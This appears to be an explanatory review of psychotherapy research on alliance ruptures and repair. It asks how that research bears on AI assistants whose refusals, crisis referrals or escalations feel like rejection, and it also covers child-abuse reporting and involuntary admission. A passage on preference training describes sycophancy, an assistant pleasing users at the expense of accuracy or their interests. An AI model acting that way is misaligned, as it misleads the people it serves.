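# Can AI assistants repair trust after a safety intervention feels like rejection?

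## What is a rupture, and how do therapists repair one?

People ask AI assistants, programs that answer messages in ordinary language, about work, health and money, and some tell them about thoughts of suicide. Developers therefore build in safety interventions, steps that limit or redirect a conversation to prevent harm. In a refusal, the assistant declines a request, either openly or by steering to another topic. In a referral, it points the user to outside help, such as a crisis line. In an escalation, it brings in another party, such as a human reviewer or the emergency services. Any of these can feel like rejection, even when it is the right thing to do.

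In an invented exchange, a user writes, "I keep thinking about ending my life." The assistant says it is sorry to read this and gives a crisis line number. The user answers, "So even you won't talk to me."

Psychotherapy researchers call what has happened by that last line a rupture, and they have studied ruptures between therapists and patients for more than thirty years. Repair is what a helper does afterwards to restore the relationship. Several studies link repair to better outcomes, which is the main reason to ask whether the idea applies to machines.

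### The alliance and what strains it

A rupture is a strain or break in the alliance, the working relationship between a helper and the person seeking help. The standard definition of the alliance comes from Bordin (1979), *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, which adapted a psychoanalytic term to fit any kind of therapy, as well as teaching and parenting. The alliance has three parts: agreement on goals (what the work is for), agreement on tasks (what each person will do), and an emotional bond. Tasks can range from free association to keeping a daily tally of how often one spoke up for oneself. Bordin argued that a task helps only to the extent that the therapist can link it vividly to the patient's own sense of what is wrong and wish to change. If a helper gives someone a crisis number without making that link, the person has no clear reason to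 call it.

*Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) sorts ruptures by the same three parts of the alliance. If a patient wants quick relief from panic and the therapist wants to work on insight, the rupture is over goals. If the patient wants to go over the past and the therapist keeps to the present, it is over tasks. If the patient feels patronised, the rupture is in the bond.

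By these definitions, each safety intervention mainly strains a different part of the alliance. A refusal strains agreement on goals, because the assistant will not work towards what the user came for. A referral strains agreement on tasks, because the user wanted to talk and instead got the job of ringing a stranger. An escalation strains the bond, because somebody else now knows what the user disclosed, perhaps without the user's consent. But strain on one part tends to spread to the others. Safran and colleagues point out that a patient whose therapist will not negotiate over tasks may come to feel disrespected, and that a patient who distrusts the therapist will find more to disagree about. In the referral example, "So even you won't talk to me" is a complaint about both the task and the bond.

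In *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair*, Muran, Eubanks and colleagues (2022) describe a rupture mainly as difficulty in collaborating, not disagreement alone. Two people can disagree respectfully and still work well together, while a patient who agrees only out of deference is not really collaborating. A refusal that the user finds reasonable may therefore not cause a rupture. A user who types "ok, thanks" after being given a crisis number may be more disengaged than one who complains.

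### Moving away and moving against

That contrast matches the field's main distinction, between withdrawal ruptures, in which the person pulls back from the helper or the work, and confrontation ruptures, in which the person moves against them. In *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022) describe people who withdraw as protecting the relationship but giving up some of their own say in it, and people who confront as asserting themselves but putting the relationship at risk.

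Many researchers identify ruptures in recorded sessions using the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), a coding manual that Eubanks, Muran and Safran wrote in 2015 and that is listed among the Center for Alliance-Focused Training's *Clinical tools*. It has seven markers of withdrawal and seven of confrontation. One withdrawal marker is the minimal response, where the person goes silent or gives clipped answers to questions meant to keep the conversation going. Another is deference, or going along without agreeing. A third is a mismatch between what someone says and how they say it. For example, one patient in the study by Muran and colleagues giggled as she described being upset with her sister. Confrontation markers include complaining about the therapist or the therapy, rejecting what the therapist suggests, and trying to control the session.

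A single sentence can show both kinds of rupture. The invented user's reply is a complaint, but "even you" also expresses some hopelessness, which the 3RS counts as withdrawal.

Confrontation is hard to overlook, but withdrawal often looks like cooperation, and the person withdrawing may not notice it or want to admit it. Safran and colleagues describe a study of 151 sessions in which patients reported a rupture in 42% of sessions, while judges working from the transcripts found signs of one in 77%. The two sets of reports showed no significant association, so the judges were not simply finding the ruptures patients reported plus some others. The study had only five patients, but observer studies generally find more ruptures than patients report. In the observer studies that Muran and colleagues review in their introduction, withdrawal markers appeared in every session and confrontation markers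 in 43% to 91% of sessions.

If a measure finds withdrawal in every session, many of the cases it counts must be trivial. This is why observers using the 3RS also rate, on a five-point scale, how much each kind of marker hurt the alliance. Any detector, human or automatic, has the same problem, because a short answer is easy to spot but it is hard to tell whether the person is tired or has given up on the conversation.

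Künsch, Fürer and colleagues (2023), in *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy*, tested whether a computer could detect minimal responses from speech pauses alone. They used 242 recorded sessions with 22 adolescents, in which observers had marked 516 ruptures. The computer did well, with an area under the curve of 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The most useful pauses were those when the therapist spoke, the patient didn't reply, and the therapist spoke again. A typed conversation with an assistant usually has no equivalent, because most assistants write only in answer to a message, so the record stops when the user goes quiet.

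*You can't really have a relationship with them* (Cirasola, Szegedi and colleagues, 2024) describes one case of withdrawal. "Morgan", a 17-year-old with severe depression and suicidal thoughts, came to seven of 28 planned sessions and then dropped out without telling her therapist. Observers rated how much she masked her feelings at an average of 4.29 out of 5 across the sessions. Yet on the alliance questionnaire at six weeks, she scored the relationship 61 out of 84, higher than her therapist's 50. A patient's own rating may therefore reveal little about her withdrawal. The researchers chose this case because it ended in dropout and a poor outcome, and Morgan had distrusted professionals from the start, so it cannot show how often withdrawal ends this way.

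### Ten strategies

The other half of the 3RS covers what therapists do about a rupture. The original manual has ten strategies. In plain words, the therapist can:

1. clear up a misunderstanding;
2. change the task or the goal;
3. explain the task, or the reason for it;
4. invite the person to talk about their thoughts and feelings towards the therapist or the therapy;
5. admit their own part in what went wrong;
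6. tell the person how the exchange feels from the therapist's side;
7. connect the rupture to a pattern between the two of them;
8. connect it to a pattern in the person's other relationships;
9. treat the person's defensiveness as understandable;
10. steer the person back to the work.

A 2022 revision, which Cirasola and colleagues used, regroups these under four headings and adds things patients do towards repair, such as admitting their own part in the rupture. Scores from the two versions therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

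### Immediate repair

Repair strategies fall roughly into two types. Immediate repair deals with the problem quickly so that therapy can resume. Exploratory repair (called "expressive" in the literature) stops the work to discuss the rupture itself.

The simplest immediate repair takes two turns. The therapist explains what they meant, corrects a misreading, or acknowledges that the patient's reaction makes sense. If that is not enough, the two can renegotiate the task. Muran and colleagues, with a panel of twelve experts in cognitive behavioural therapy, drew up three ways to do this. The therapist may change the task, for example by noticing that a patient dreads an exercise and making it easier without discussion. They may ask what is getting in the way and then look for an alternative with the patient. Or they may explain the reasons for the original task more clearly, so that the patient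 agrees to it.

They then checked the three routes against videotapes of twelve sessions from six cases. Most of the steps appeared, but out of order, as therapists tried one thing, dropped it, tried another and went back. One therapist told a patient who doubted an exercise, "Maybe it's not you, maybe I didn't give you the right exercise", and asked what would suit him. He proposed an end-of-day review, and they did that instead. In four of the six cases, the patient and therapist agreed on the original task again after the therapist explained it and persisted.

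That last finding matters for safety interventions because an assistant often cannot drop the intervention. If the crisis number has to stay, the assistant can only partly change the task, so it is left with explaining it. Repeating the approach once sometimes worked, but repeating it several times without success was common enough that the coders named it "headbanging", and the study counts it as a failure to respond to the patient. An assistant that answers "So even you won't talk to me" with the same number in the same words is starting to make this mistake.

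The evidence here is thin. The study had four therapists, all working with patients who had personality disorders, and it deliberately sampled sessions where the alliance had dipped and then recovered. It therefore describes what successful repairs looked like, but without failed repairs for comparison, it can't show which strategies caused them.

### Exploratory repair

The four-stage model of exploratory repair comes from an earlier study of the same kind, in which Safran and Muran compared 16 matched sessions from eight cases. Suppose a human counsellor had given out the crisis number and heard the invented user's reply.

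The counsellor first addresses the rupture by saying openly that something has just gone wrong between them: "I gave you that number, and it sounds as if it felt like being sent away." Therapists call this metacommunication, or talking about the conversation as it happens.

Next, the therapist and client explore what the rupture was like. The therapist asks about it, listens without getting defensive, and takes responsibility where appropriate. Clients who confronted the therapist typically move from anger to hurt and disappointment, while those who withdrew move from hedged, half-retracted complaints to clearer ones.

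At some point the person is likely to back off ("forget it, it's fine"), often because they fear how the counsellor will take what they have said. The counsellor then explores this avoidance too, instead of accepting it with relief. This stage can recur at any time, and Muran and colleagues count it as a further rupture within the repair.

The last stage is to recognise the underlying need. In a confrontation, this is commonly a wish for care, and the invented user might eventually say, "I didn't want to be alone with this tonight." In a withdrawal, it is usually a need to assert oneself, and a good result is a plain statement such as "I don't find this task helpful." A successful repair of a withdrawal can therefore end with the person objecting more than before, so scoring conversations by how content the user sounds would count it as a failure.

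Few repairs go through all four stages, especially in one session, and Muran and colleagues note that exploring the rupture at all can mean a good deal to a patient. Safran and colleagues describe a repair that took two sessions with Liz, a 26-year-old with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. Her therapist was alerted by a feeling of pressure in himself rather than by anything Liz said. He noticed that he kept asking her concrete questions to keep things smooth, and he told her so. She answered that he was in charge because he was the doctor. He asked what his being the doctor meant to her, and it emerged that she had been trying to work out what he wanted so that she wouldn't disappoint him. In the next session she began, unprompted, to talk about submitting to men in the same way.

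Therapists still rely on clinical judgment to decide which type of repair suits which patient. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) propose making that decision at intake, based on how the patient gets on with other people. A patient with steady relationships may only need a misunderstanding cleared up, while one whose main trouble is with other people may need rupture work as the core of the treatment. They say that nobody has tested this scheme directly.

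### What experts would do first

There is somewhat more evidence on timing. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), in *Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance*, asked therapists of different schools what works, in three phases. First, 69 therapists described ruptures. Then 177 therapists wrote responses to these situations, and the researchers identified the strategies behind them. Finally, 134 peer-nominated experts rated how effective each strategy would be, with about 22 experts per situation.

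The experts agreed on validating the client's experience and exploring the rupture in the session where it happens. They generally rated change-oriented work as less effective in that session but effective in later ones. Change-oriented work here means trying to change how the client deals with people, or pointing out patterns in how the client thinks, feels or behaves, but not adjusting the task. Of the ten strategies, numbers 4 and 9 therefore come first, and numbers 7 and 8 can wait for later sessions.

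The invented exchange shows why the order might matter. When the user says "even you", a natural next question is who else has turned them away. That could be a good question a week later, but asked straight after the crisis number, it moves the subject from what the assistant just did to what is wrong with the user's life. The ratings, however, are experienced people's judgments of what should work in written situations. They didn't measure whether any client recovered, so they deserve about as much weight as a good second opinion.

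### Where the comparison stops

Chat assistants run on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Prediction alone produces plausible text that may not be helpful, so developers train the model further. In preference training, people or other models compare possible replies, and the training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. The model learns whatever the raters reward, and one known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A model trained this way can produce sentences that fit most of the ten strategies, but it may not choose well among them.

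An assistant that chose its words perfectly would still lack much of what a therapeutic alliance depends on. Therapist and patient have what Bordin called an "agreed-upon contract." They know what the treatment is for, what each will do, and who pays. A user who opens a chat window hasn't agreed to any treatment goals and may have come for help with a spreadsheet. The assistant's aim of preventing harm comes from its developer, and the user often learns of it only when the crisis number appears. Bordin remarked in a footnote that prison staff and inmates tend to settle on an arrangement of their own, to get through their time together with as little upset as possible. A user who learns which words bring up the crisis number and avoids them has reached a similar arrangement with the assistant, and their conversations would look smooth to an observer.

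Therapists and assistants also differ in accountability. A therapist typically answers to a professional body and can lose the right to practise. The company behind an assistant may have to answer to courts or regulators, but no one in the conversation has a professional duty to the user. An assistant's apology therefore means less than a therapist's, because no one in the conversation takes responsibility by admitting a part in the rupture. Strategy 6 transfers even less well to assistants, because it depends on the therapist having felt something, as Liz's therapist had.

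Bordin observed that two people who expect to meet several times a week for years will care more about liking each other than two who expect to part within three months. Many assistants keep few or no notes from one conversation to the next. The experts' advice to leave patterns for a later session depends on having a later session, with a helper who remembers the earlier one. For the invented user, the conversation with the crisis number in it may be the only chance at repair.

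## Does repair improve outcomes, and can therapists be taught to do it?

Psychotherapy patients whose alliance with their therapist dips and then recovers tend to finish treatment better off, but it is much harder to show that the recovery is what helped them. Training therapists in repair has had little measurable effect on patients' symptoms, though it may keep some patients from dropping out.

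### Alliance and improvement

Most of the numbers here come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies into one estimate. The estimate is usually a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Psychologists conventionally call .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large.

The alliance itself has by far the most evidence. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies of face-to-face and internet therapy, with more than 30,000 patients. Patients with a stronger alliance tended to have better outcomes (r = .28). The alliance accounted for about 8% of the variation in outcomes (the square of the correlation), or about 5% when it was measured early in treatment.

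Measuring the alliance early doesn't settle whether it came before the improvement, because some patients improve within the first few sessions and may well think more highly of the therapist as a result. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2020), a later meta-analysis by Flückiger's group, used individual patients' records instead of each study's averages, so it could follow the order of events. Alliance and symptoms predicted each other, at least early in treatment. *Reciprocal Dynamics of Therapeutic Alliance and Depressive Symptoms* (2025) found the same in inpatients with persistent depression. When a patient's alliance score rose, their symptoms later fell, and when their symptoms fell, their alliance score later rose.

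That study compared each patient with themselves at other times, so a generally agreeable personality can't explain the result. Something else that changed during treatment, such as good news from home, still could. But it is reasonable to think that the alliance causes some, though not all, of the improvement attributed to it.

### Two ways to find a rupture

Researchers measure ruptures directly or indirectly. Some measure them directly by giving patients or therapists a questionnaire after the session that asks whether there was any tension or misunderstanding between them, or by having observers code a recording with the 3RS. Others infer ruptures from the ordinary alliance questionnaires that patients complete after their sessions. They treat a sudden drop in the score as a rupture and a return to the earlier level as a repair.

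The indirect method is easy to apply to large samples, but researchers must decide how big a drop in score counts as a rupture. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019) lists several rules, including a drop of one point, a drop of one standard deviation, any drop since the previous session, and a score unusually low for that patient. In the studies it tabulates, the share of cases with a repair runs from 15% to 81%. The lowest figure comes from 605 patients in treatments of 3 to 22 sessions, with a one-point rule. The highest comes from 129 patients in 30-session treatments, with a rule based on each patient's own average. Longer treatment gives more opportunities for a repair, but the different rules must also explain part of such a wide range.

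Indirect measures tend to miss ruptures that begin and end within one session. They can also miss withdrawal, as seems to have happened with Morgan, whose alliance score was high. Muran asks whether these scores partly measure compliance, and mentions an early study in which patients with friendly, submissive habits reported better alliances. The scores can also drop for reasons unrelated to the therapist, such as a bad week at work.

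Direct measures also have gaps. Patients report fewer ruptures than observers find, and observer studies are usually small because coding recordings takes so long. Schenk, Fürer and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* that direct and indirect measures agree poorly. Two studies of "repair" may therefore be measuring different events. A satisfaction score for an AI assistant would have the same weaknesses as other indirect measures.

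### Repaired ruptures, compared with what?

The first meta-analysis of repair, by Safran and colleagues, covered only three studies and 148 patients. Patients whose therapy included a rupture and repair did better. The correlation was .24, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from .09 to .39. The smallest study, with 25 patients, had the largest correlation, .39, and was the only one that was statistically significant on its own.

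All three studies measured repair indirectly, by whether a questionnaire score fell and then rose again. Nobody checked whether the therapist had done anything to raise it. The study of 25 patients collected alliance ratings at only eight sessions of a treatment lasting up to 52, so a drop and the recovery after it could be many weeks apart.

The comparison group of patients without a rupture-repair episode was also mixed. It included patients whose alliance fell and stayed down as well as patients whose alliance never fell.

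*Alliance Rupture Repair* (Eubanks, Muran and Safran, 2018), a larger meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,314 patients, found a correlation of r = .29 between repair and outcome, with an interval from .10 to .47. It used both direct and indirect measures of repair. Its abstract describes a comparison between patients whose ruptures were repaired and patients whose ruptures were not. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) says the comparison group also included patients with no ruptures, which would make the comparison less clean. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology*, a later paper on measuring ruptures from moment to moment, describes the group the same way.

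The difference matters because Drug and Alcohol Findings suggests that a repaired rupture may do a patient more good than a relationship with no ruptures. The pooled result doesn't support this on either reading. According to the authors' abstract, the comparison left out patients without ruptures, while the other accounts group them with patients whose ruptures went unrepaired, who probably did worst.

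A mixed comparison group can mislead. Suppose, using invented figures, that 65% of patients with no rupture recover, compared with 60% of those with a repaired rupture and 30% of those with an unrepaired one. If the comparison group is half "no rupture" and half "unrepaired", 47.5% of it will recover. The repaired group then does 12.5 points better than the comparison group, even though patients with no rupture did best. So these meta-analyses give no reason to think that a good repair makes a mistaken intervention harmless, let alone useful.

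### How big is r = .29?

A correlation of .29 means that repair is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes (.29 squared). Comparing two groups of patients makes the size of that association easier to judge. If 100 patients had repaired ruptures, 100 had unrepaired ones, and half of all 200 did well, a correlation of .29 would mean that roughly 64 patients in the repaired group did well, compared with 36 in the unrepaired group. The split would be 55 to 45 at the low end of the confidence interval and about 73 to 27 at the high end.

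These recovery rates express the correlation as numbers of patients and are not actual results. Repair could be credited with all 28 extra patients only if it had caused the whole difference.

The result also depended a good deal on when ruptures and repairs were measured. Schenk and colleagues report a correlation of .13, not quite significant, in studies that measured them only in early sessions, and .38 in studies that covered the whole treatment. They find this encouraging, reasoning that early sessions mostly reflect what patients bring with them and later sessions reflect more of what happens in therapy. A less encouraging explanation is that patients who are getting better by the end of treatment may rate everything more highly, including the therapist, so a recovering alliance score could partly be a second measure of the outcome. The early figure is also closer to an assistant's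 situation, since an assistant may have only a single conversation to work with.

### Ruptures and worse outcomes

*Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) was the first meta-analysis of ruptures themselves, rather than their repair. It covered adult psychotherapy and included only direct measures of rupture. More ruptures, or more intense ones, were associated with worse outcomes (r = −.21, interval roughly −.29 to −.13). In the two-group illustration, about 40% of the group with more or worse ruptures would do well, compared with about 60% of the other group.

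The estimate comes from four studies, with 18 correlations from 301 clients. The researchers had found 27 studies that met their other criteria, but 23 of them didn't report how ruptures related to outcome. If authors were more likely to report this relationship when it came out as expected, the pooled estimate would be too large. The researchers checked for missing results and found no sign of this, but with only four studies they could easily have missed it.

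The four studies also differed widely, covering psychodynamic therapy, a treatment programme for sex offenders, therapy for young people with borderline personality disorder, and three short treatments for adults with personality disorders. In the sex offender programme, the ruptures men reported were unrelated to how much they gained from treatment. Twelve of the 18 correlations came from a study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder (Gersh and colleagues, 2017), which used the 3RS at sessions 3, 9 and 15 of treatments that averaged 16 sessions. In the table, a negative number means that more ruptures, or more intense ones, went with a worse outcome.

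| Outcome | Rupture measure | Session 3 | Session 9 | Session 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social adjustment, rated by the patient | Number | −.32 | −.28 | .30 |
| Social adjustment, rated by the patient | Intensity | −.25 | −.16 | .24 |
| Borderline symptoms, rated by someone else | Number | −.18 | −.42 | −.43 |
| Borderline symptoms, rated by someone else | Intensity | −.17 | −.36 | −.40 |

Patients with more ruptures at session 3 ended up with poorer social adjustment, but those with more ruptures at session 15 ended up with better adjustment. Perhaps some of the patients who argued with their therapist near the end had learned to speak up for themselves, which the repair literature counts as progress. But late ruptures were also associated with worse borderline symptoms, and that correlation grew as therapy went on. With only 44 patients, a correlation of .30 is barely distinguishable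 from zero, so the late results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them much. They do show that an average across sessions can hide a relationship that differs between points in therapy.

Babl and colleagues had hoped to test the effect of repair, but they say the original studies didn't report their results in a way that allowed it. We therefore can't tell from their analysis whether repaired ruptures still do harm or whether unrepaired ones account for all of the −.21. They also warn that clients who are already doing badly may have more trouble with their therapists, in which case ruptures would be a symptom of poor progress rather than its cause.

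### Why repair might not be the cause

The same doubt applies to the repair findings, because the patients whose alliances recover may have been easier to help anyway. In the study of 25 patients mentioned above, those with more severe personality problems at the start formed weaker early alliances and were less likely to show a dip and recovery. A patient who can say "that annoyed me" and then listen to the answer has an ability that probably helps outside therapy too.

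Better therapists could produce the same pattern. A therapist who is good at calming an offended patient may also be good at other parts of therapy, and those could be why the patient improves. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that the link between alliance and outcome varied with an index of how much therapists contributed to the alliance. The result held after the researchers controlled for who did the rating, study design and whether patients had personality disorders. In a randomised trial, *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, 23 therapists each saw two clients for seven sessions. Clients of therapists with stronger interpersonal skills improved more, while the therapists' level of training made a negligible difference.

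Counting repairs doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier study of adolescents with borderline personality disorder, Schenk and colleagues found more ruptures per session among those who later dropped out than among those who stayed, but therapists had tried to repair the same proportion of ruptures in both groups. In another study of patients with the disorder, withdrawal persisted among those who didn't recover, even when observers had judged the previous session's rupture resolved.

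The content of repairs may matter more than their number. Daly and colleagues (2010) compared three adolescents who recovered with three who didn't. They used a model of repair that runs from acknowledging the rupture, through exploring and negotiating it, to closure. Therapists got through more of these stages with the adolescents who recovered, and more often stayed near the beginning with those who didn't. But a therapist can only negotiate with a willing patient, so the patients may have determined how far the repairs went.

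There is still little evidence on adolescents in general. A 2025 systematic review, *Alliance rupture–repair and treatment outcome in youth psychotherapy*, found only six studies.

An experiment could separate these explanations, but researchers won't randomly assign some therapists not to repair the relationship when a patient is offended. The practical alternative is to teach repair to some therapists and not to others, then compare how their patients do.

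### What training has achieved

In 2011, Safran and colleagues reported that training therapists in rupture repair helped patients. They found a correlation of r = .65, across eight studies and 376 patients, when they compared patients before and after treatment with trained therapists. This is weak evidence that the training helps, because many patients also improve with untrained therapists, and some improve with time alone. The correlation was .15 in comparisons with control groups. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Eubanks, Muran and Safran found no statistically significant benefit from the training.

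| Analysis, trained against control | Studies | Sample | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, all studies | 7 | 343 patients | .15 | .04 to .26 |
| 2011, without one outlier | 6 | 321 patients | .11 | .01 to .21 |
| 2018 | 6 | 276 trainees | .11 | −.09 to .30 |

The two estimates are close, although reviews sometimes present the results as contradictory. The 2011 outlier compared 11 depressed patients whose therapists had learned to repair ruptures with 10 people on a waiting list who had no therapy, so it tested therapy as a whole and not the training alone. Without that study, the 2011 figure falls to .11, the same as in 2018. The results differ in their uncertainty, because the 2018 interval includes zero and a small harm. A correlation of .11 would be worth having if it were real (roughly 55 against 45 in the two-group illustration), but the data can't show that it is.

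Both analyses suggest that training helps more in some settings than in others. In the 2018 analysis, the benefit was larger when fewer patients had personality disorders, when the training was closer to cognitive behavioural than psychodynamic therapy, and when treatment was brief. In the 2011 analysis, the correlation was .22 for short, mostly cognitive behavioural treatments of depression and anxiety, and .04 for longer psychodynamic or relational treatments of personality and interpersonal problems, a difference that was not quite significant. Treatment length, type of therapy and patients' problems varied together in the 2011 analysis, so it is impossible to tell which mattered. Cognitive behavioural therapists may have had more to gain because their usual training puts less emphasis on the relationship, but this is only a guess.

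Training can also go wrong. In a Vanderbilt University study included in the 2011 analysis, therapists' skills got worse in some respects after training, and most of them hadn't reached basic competence in the therapy they were learning.

The evidence on dropout is more promising. Gumz, Kästner and colleagues (2025), in *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach*, bring together figures from three earlier trials:

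- In a trial of problem-solving therapy for depression, 6% and 3% of patients dropped out in two groups whose therapists had supervision focused on the alliance, against 35% where therapists had no supervision.
- In a trial of cognitive therapy for depression with 11 patients in each group, nobody dropped out with the added repair techniques, against 27% (three patients) without them.
- In a trial for personality disorders, 20% dropped out of a therapy built around rupture repair, against 37% and 46% in two standard therapies.

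These differences are large, but the trials were small, and in the first one any kind of supervision might have helped. Still, lower dropout is the effect one would most expect from repair, since a patient who feels dismissed can quit therapy long before their symptoms change. The equivalent with an assistant is a user who closes the window when the crisis number appears.

### One training trial in detail

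The most informative trial, which Muran describes at length, tested alliance-focused training, a programme by the New York group behind the 3RS. Doctoral students in clinical psychology first learned a 30-session cognitive behavioural therapy for personality disorders, then began treating patients. One group started the alliance training after session 8 and the other after session 16.

The staggered start allowed the researchers to make two comparisons. They could compare each therapist's behaviour with the same patient before and after training. They could also compare the two groups between sessions 8 and 16, when only one group had the training, to separate its effect from the ordinary changes that come as two people get used to each other.

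The trainees studied recordings of sessions, practised mindfulness, and role-played difficult moments under pressure with continuous feedback. The training aimed to help them recognise and repair ruptures, and stay steady while a patient was angry or upset. One trainee wrote afterwards that supervision had helped by "pointing out ruptures that I was not aware of". Another had been afraid of a patient's anger and learned to tell the patient so, which made it easier for both of them to talk. These comments come from the therapists whose patients changed most, so they show the training at its best.

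Observers rated how therapists and patients behaved towards each other. After the training, therapists criticised and controlled less, affirmed more, and said more about their own reactions. Patients also became more open and less inclined to appease the therapist or follow their lead. The change in patients is the stronger evidence because they had received no training.

The trial's main result concerned behaviour in the session, though, not recovery. Patients who expressed themselves more did have better outcomes, but that is another correlation. Every therapist had been trained by session 16, so there was no untrained group for comparison at the end. The method's inventors also ran the trial, and an independent team might have less success with it. The trial does show that novices can learn to behave differently in a rupture within a few months, and that patients respond to the difference.

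### Trials since 2019

More recent work has often used deliberate practice, in which therapists rehearse one narrow skill repeatedly and get feedback each time. In *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues (2024) randomised 37 Swedish cognitive behavioural therapists to an eight-week online course or a waiting list. Those on the course spent 55 minutes a week role-playing a skill, such as answering a patient who says the therapy doesn't seem a good fit. Patients rated the alliance anonymously before and after the course.

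The course didn't improve patient ratings. If anything, they dropped for therapists who had taken it and rose for those still waiting, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = .054). The trial was a pilot with several weaknesses. It had 120 patient ratings before the course but only 64 after, and because the ratings were anonymous, the researchers couldn't follow individual patients over time. A master's student led the course, and the therapists got most of their feedback from each other. Rupture repair was only part of the course, which also covered general therapy skills.

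Even so, the result fits with others that Lagerberg and colleagues review. In two randomised studies, therapists who had done deliberate practice responded better than those who had attended an ordinary workshop, but both studies tested them with simulated patients. In a study of seven doctoral students, the students thought their alliances had improved, but their clients' ratings showed no significant change. Therapists can evidently get better at the exercise without real clients noticing. An assistant that developers test only on simulated users could likewise do better in tests without real users noticing.

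Another approach is to use systems that compare each patient's progress scores with the expected course and alert the therapist if the patient falls behind. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (Boswell, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) finds convincing evidence that such feedback improves outcomes, most of all for patients who are off track. One of these systems includes advice on repairing ruptures. Muran credits that system with a medium-sized effect in preventing treatment failure, but adds that nobody knows whether or how therapists use the advice. Much of the effect may come from the alert itself, which would make sense if therapists have more trouble noticing a problem than knowing what to say about it.

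Therapists still rely largely on judgment when deciding what to say. Boswell and colleagues point out that little precise evidence shows which repair strategy works for which kind of rupture, and that no single response is likely to work for every clinician. A developer therefore couldn't use this research to give an assistant a rule such as "after a complaint, apologise, and after a short answer, ask a question".

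Larger trials are under way. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* describes a randomised trial of skills practice for therapists in training. Gumz and colleagues are testing rupture repair more directly, in a trial planned to include 120 trainee therapists and 240 depressed patients at 17 German training institutes. Half the therapists get a two-day workshop and then supervision in which they act out a rupture from a recent session, sometimes playing their own patient. Patients don't know which group their therapist is in. The main outcomes are depressive symptoms after 20 weeks and then dropout, which the researchers hope to cut from 30% to 12.5%. Recruitment began in July 2024 and was still under way a year later.

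This trial could show whether teaching repair helps patients with depression. But for safety reasons it excludes anyone with acute suicidal plans or a suicide attempt in the past six months, the patients for whom a therapist is most likely to have to intervene.

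## Does trust recover after a clinician acts to keep someone safe?

Clinicians sometimes have to protect people against their wishes. A psychiatrist may have a suicidal patient admitted to hospital, a therapist may tell a parent what a client said in confidence or report suspected child abuse, and a crisis line may send the police to a caller's home. These cases are the closest human parallel to an assistant's safety intervention, because the protective act itself damages trust and can't simply be withdrawn.

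Therapists say most of their relationships with clients survive a child abuse report. Patients who have been hospitalized give a more mixed account, and some keep seeing a clinician but stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

### Reporting child abuse

The clearest figures on whether therapy continues come from research on child abuse reporting. American therapists must report a reasonable suspicion of abuse or neglect, even if the suspect is their own client. Weinstein (2000), in *Mental health professionals' experiences reporting suspected child abuse and maltreatment*, surveyed 258 professionals about one report each had made to New York State's register in 1993. In more than 72% of cases, the report hadn't disrupted the relationship, and in many it had helped the therapy. In about 27%, the client stayed resistant or left soon afterwards.

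The 27% includes clients who stayed but never regained trust, so the share who left must be somewhat lower. An earlier study by Watson and Levine found that about a quarter of clients dropped out shortly after a report and that 40% of cases improved.

The survey figures all come from therapists' judgments. Therapists know when a client stops coming, but they may not notice when a client who still comes has stopped confiding in them. Therapists whose reports went badly may also have been less willing to answer the survey.

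The 72% figure also comes from reports that therapists mostly made with some care. They typically told the client directly before reporting, and most did something extra afterwards, such as phoning the client or scheduling more sessions. A report with no warning or follow-up might do more damage. Even so, about 40% of the therapists hadn't explained the limits of confidentiality until the client brought up something reportable. Most said that explaining the limits didn't deter clients from starting therapy, but a survey about clients in therapy would miss anyone the warning had put off.

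Two other surveys examined which relationships fared best after a report. *Therapist Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse and Maltreatment* (Weinstein, Levine and colleagues, 2001) drew on responses from 176 professionals. Outcomes were better when the relationship had been good beforehand, when the client had been in therapy longer, and when the therapist handled the report more effectively. *Effects of Legally Mandated Child-Abuse Reports on the Therapeutic Relationship* (Steinberg, Levine and Doueck, 1997), a survey of 907 psychologists, also found that the alliance predicted the outcome, as did how explicit the therapist was and whether the client was the suspected abuser.

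The therapists already knew the outcome when they described the earlier relationship, so hindsight may have strengthened the link. If the link is real, it is discouraging for a helper who has only just met the person.

Some of the damage may be beyond repair because the client correctly sees that the therapist is also protecting someone else. Anderson, Steinberg and colleagues (1992), in *Consequences and Dilemmas in Therapeutic Relationships with Families*, interviewed 30 therapists who had recently made a report. The duty to report made it unclear, especially with families, who the client was and whose interests the therapist should protect. An assistant that refuses to help a user find an ex-partner's new address is in the same position. It can explain the refusal politely, but it is still putting the ex-partner's safety ahead of what the user wants.

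### Involuntary admission

Researchers studying hospital admission more often ask the patients. Jones, Gius and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the impact of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization on youth*, interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been hospitalized involuntarily at least once. Three quarters said it had damaged their trust, and some no longer wanted to disclose suicidal feelings as a result. Some hid these feelings from clinicians they still saw regularly. Those clinicians, if asked, might have described the relationship as intact.

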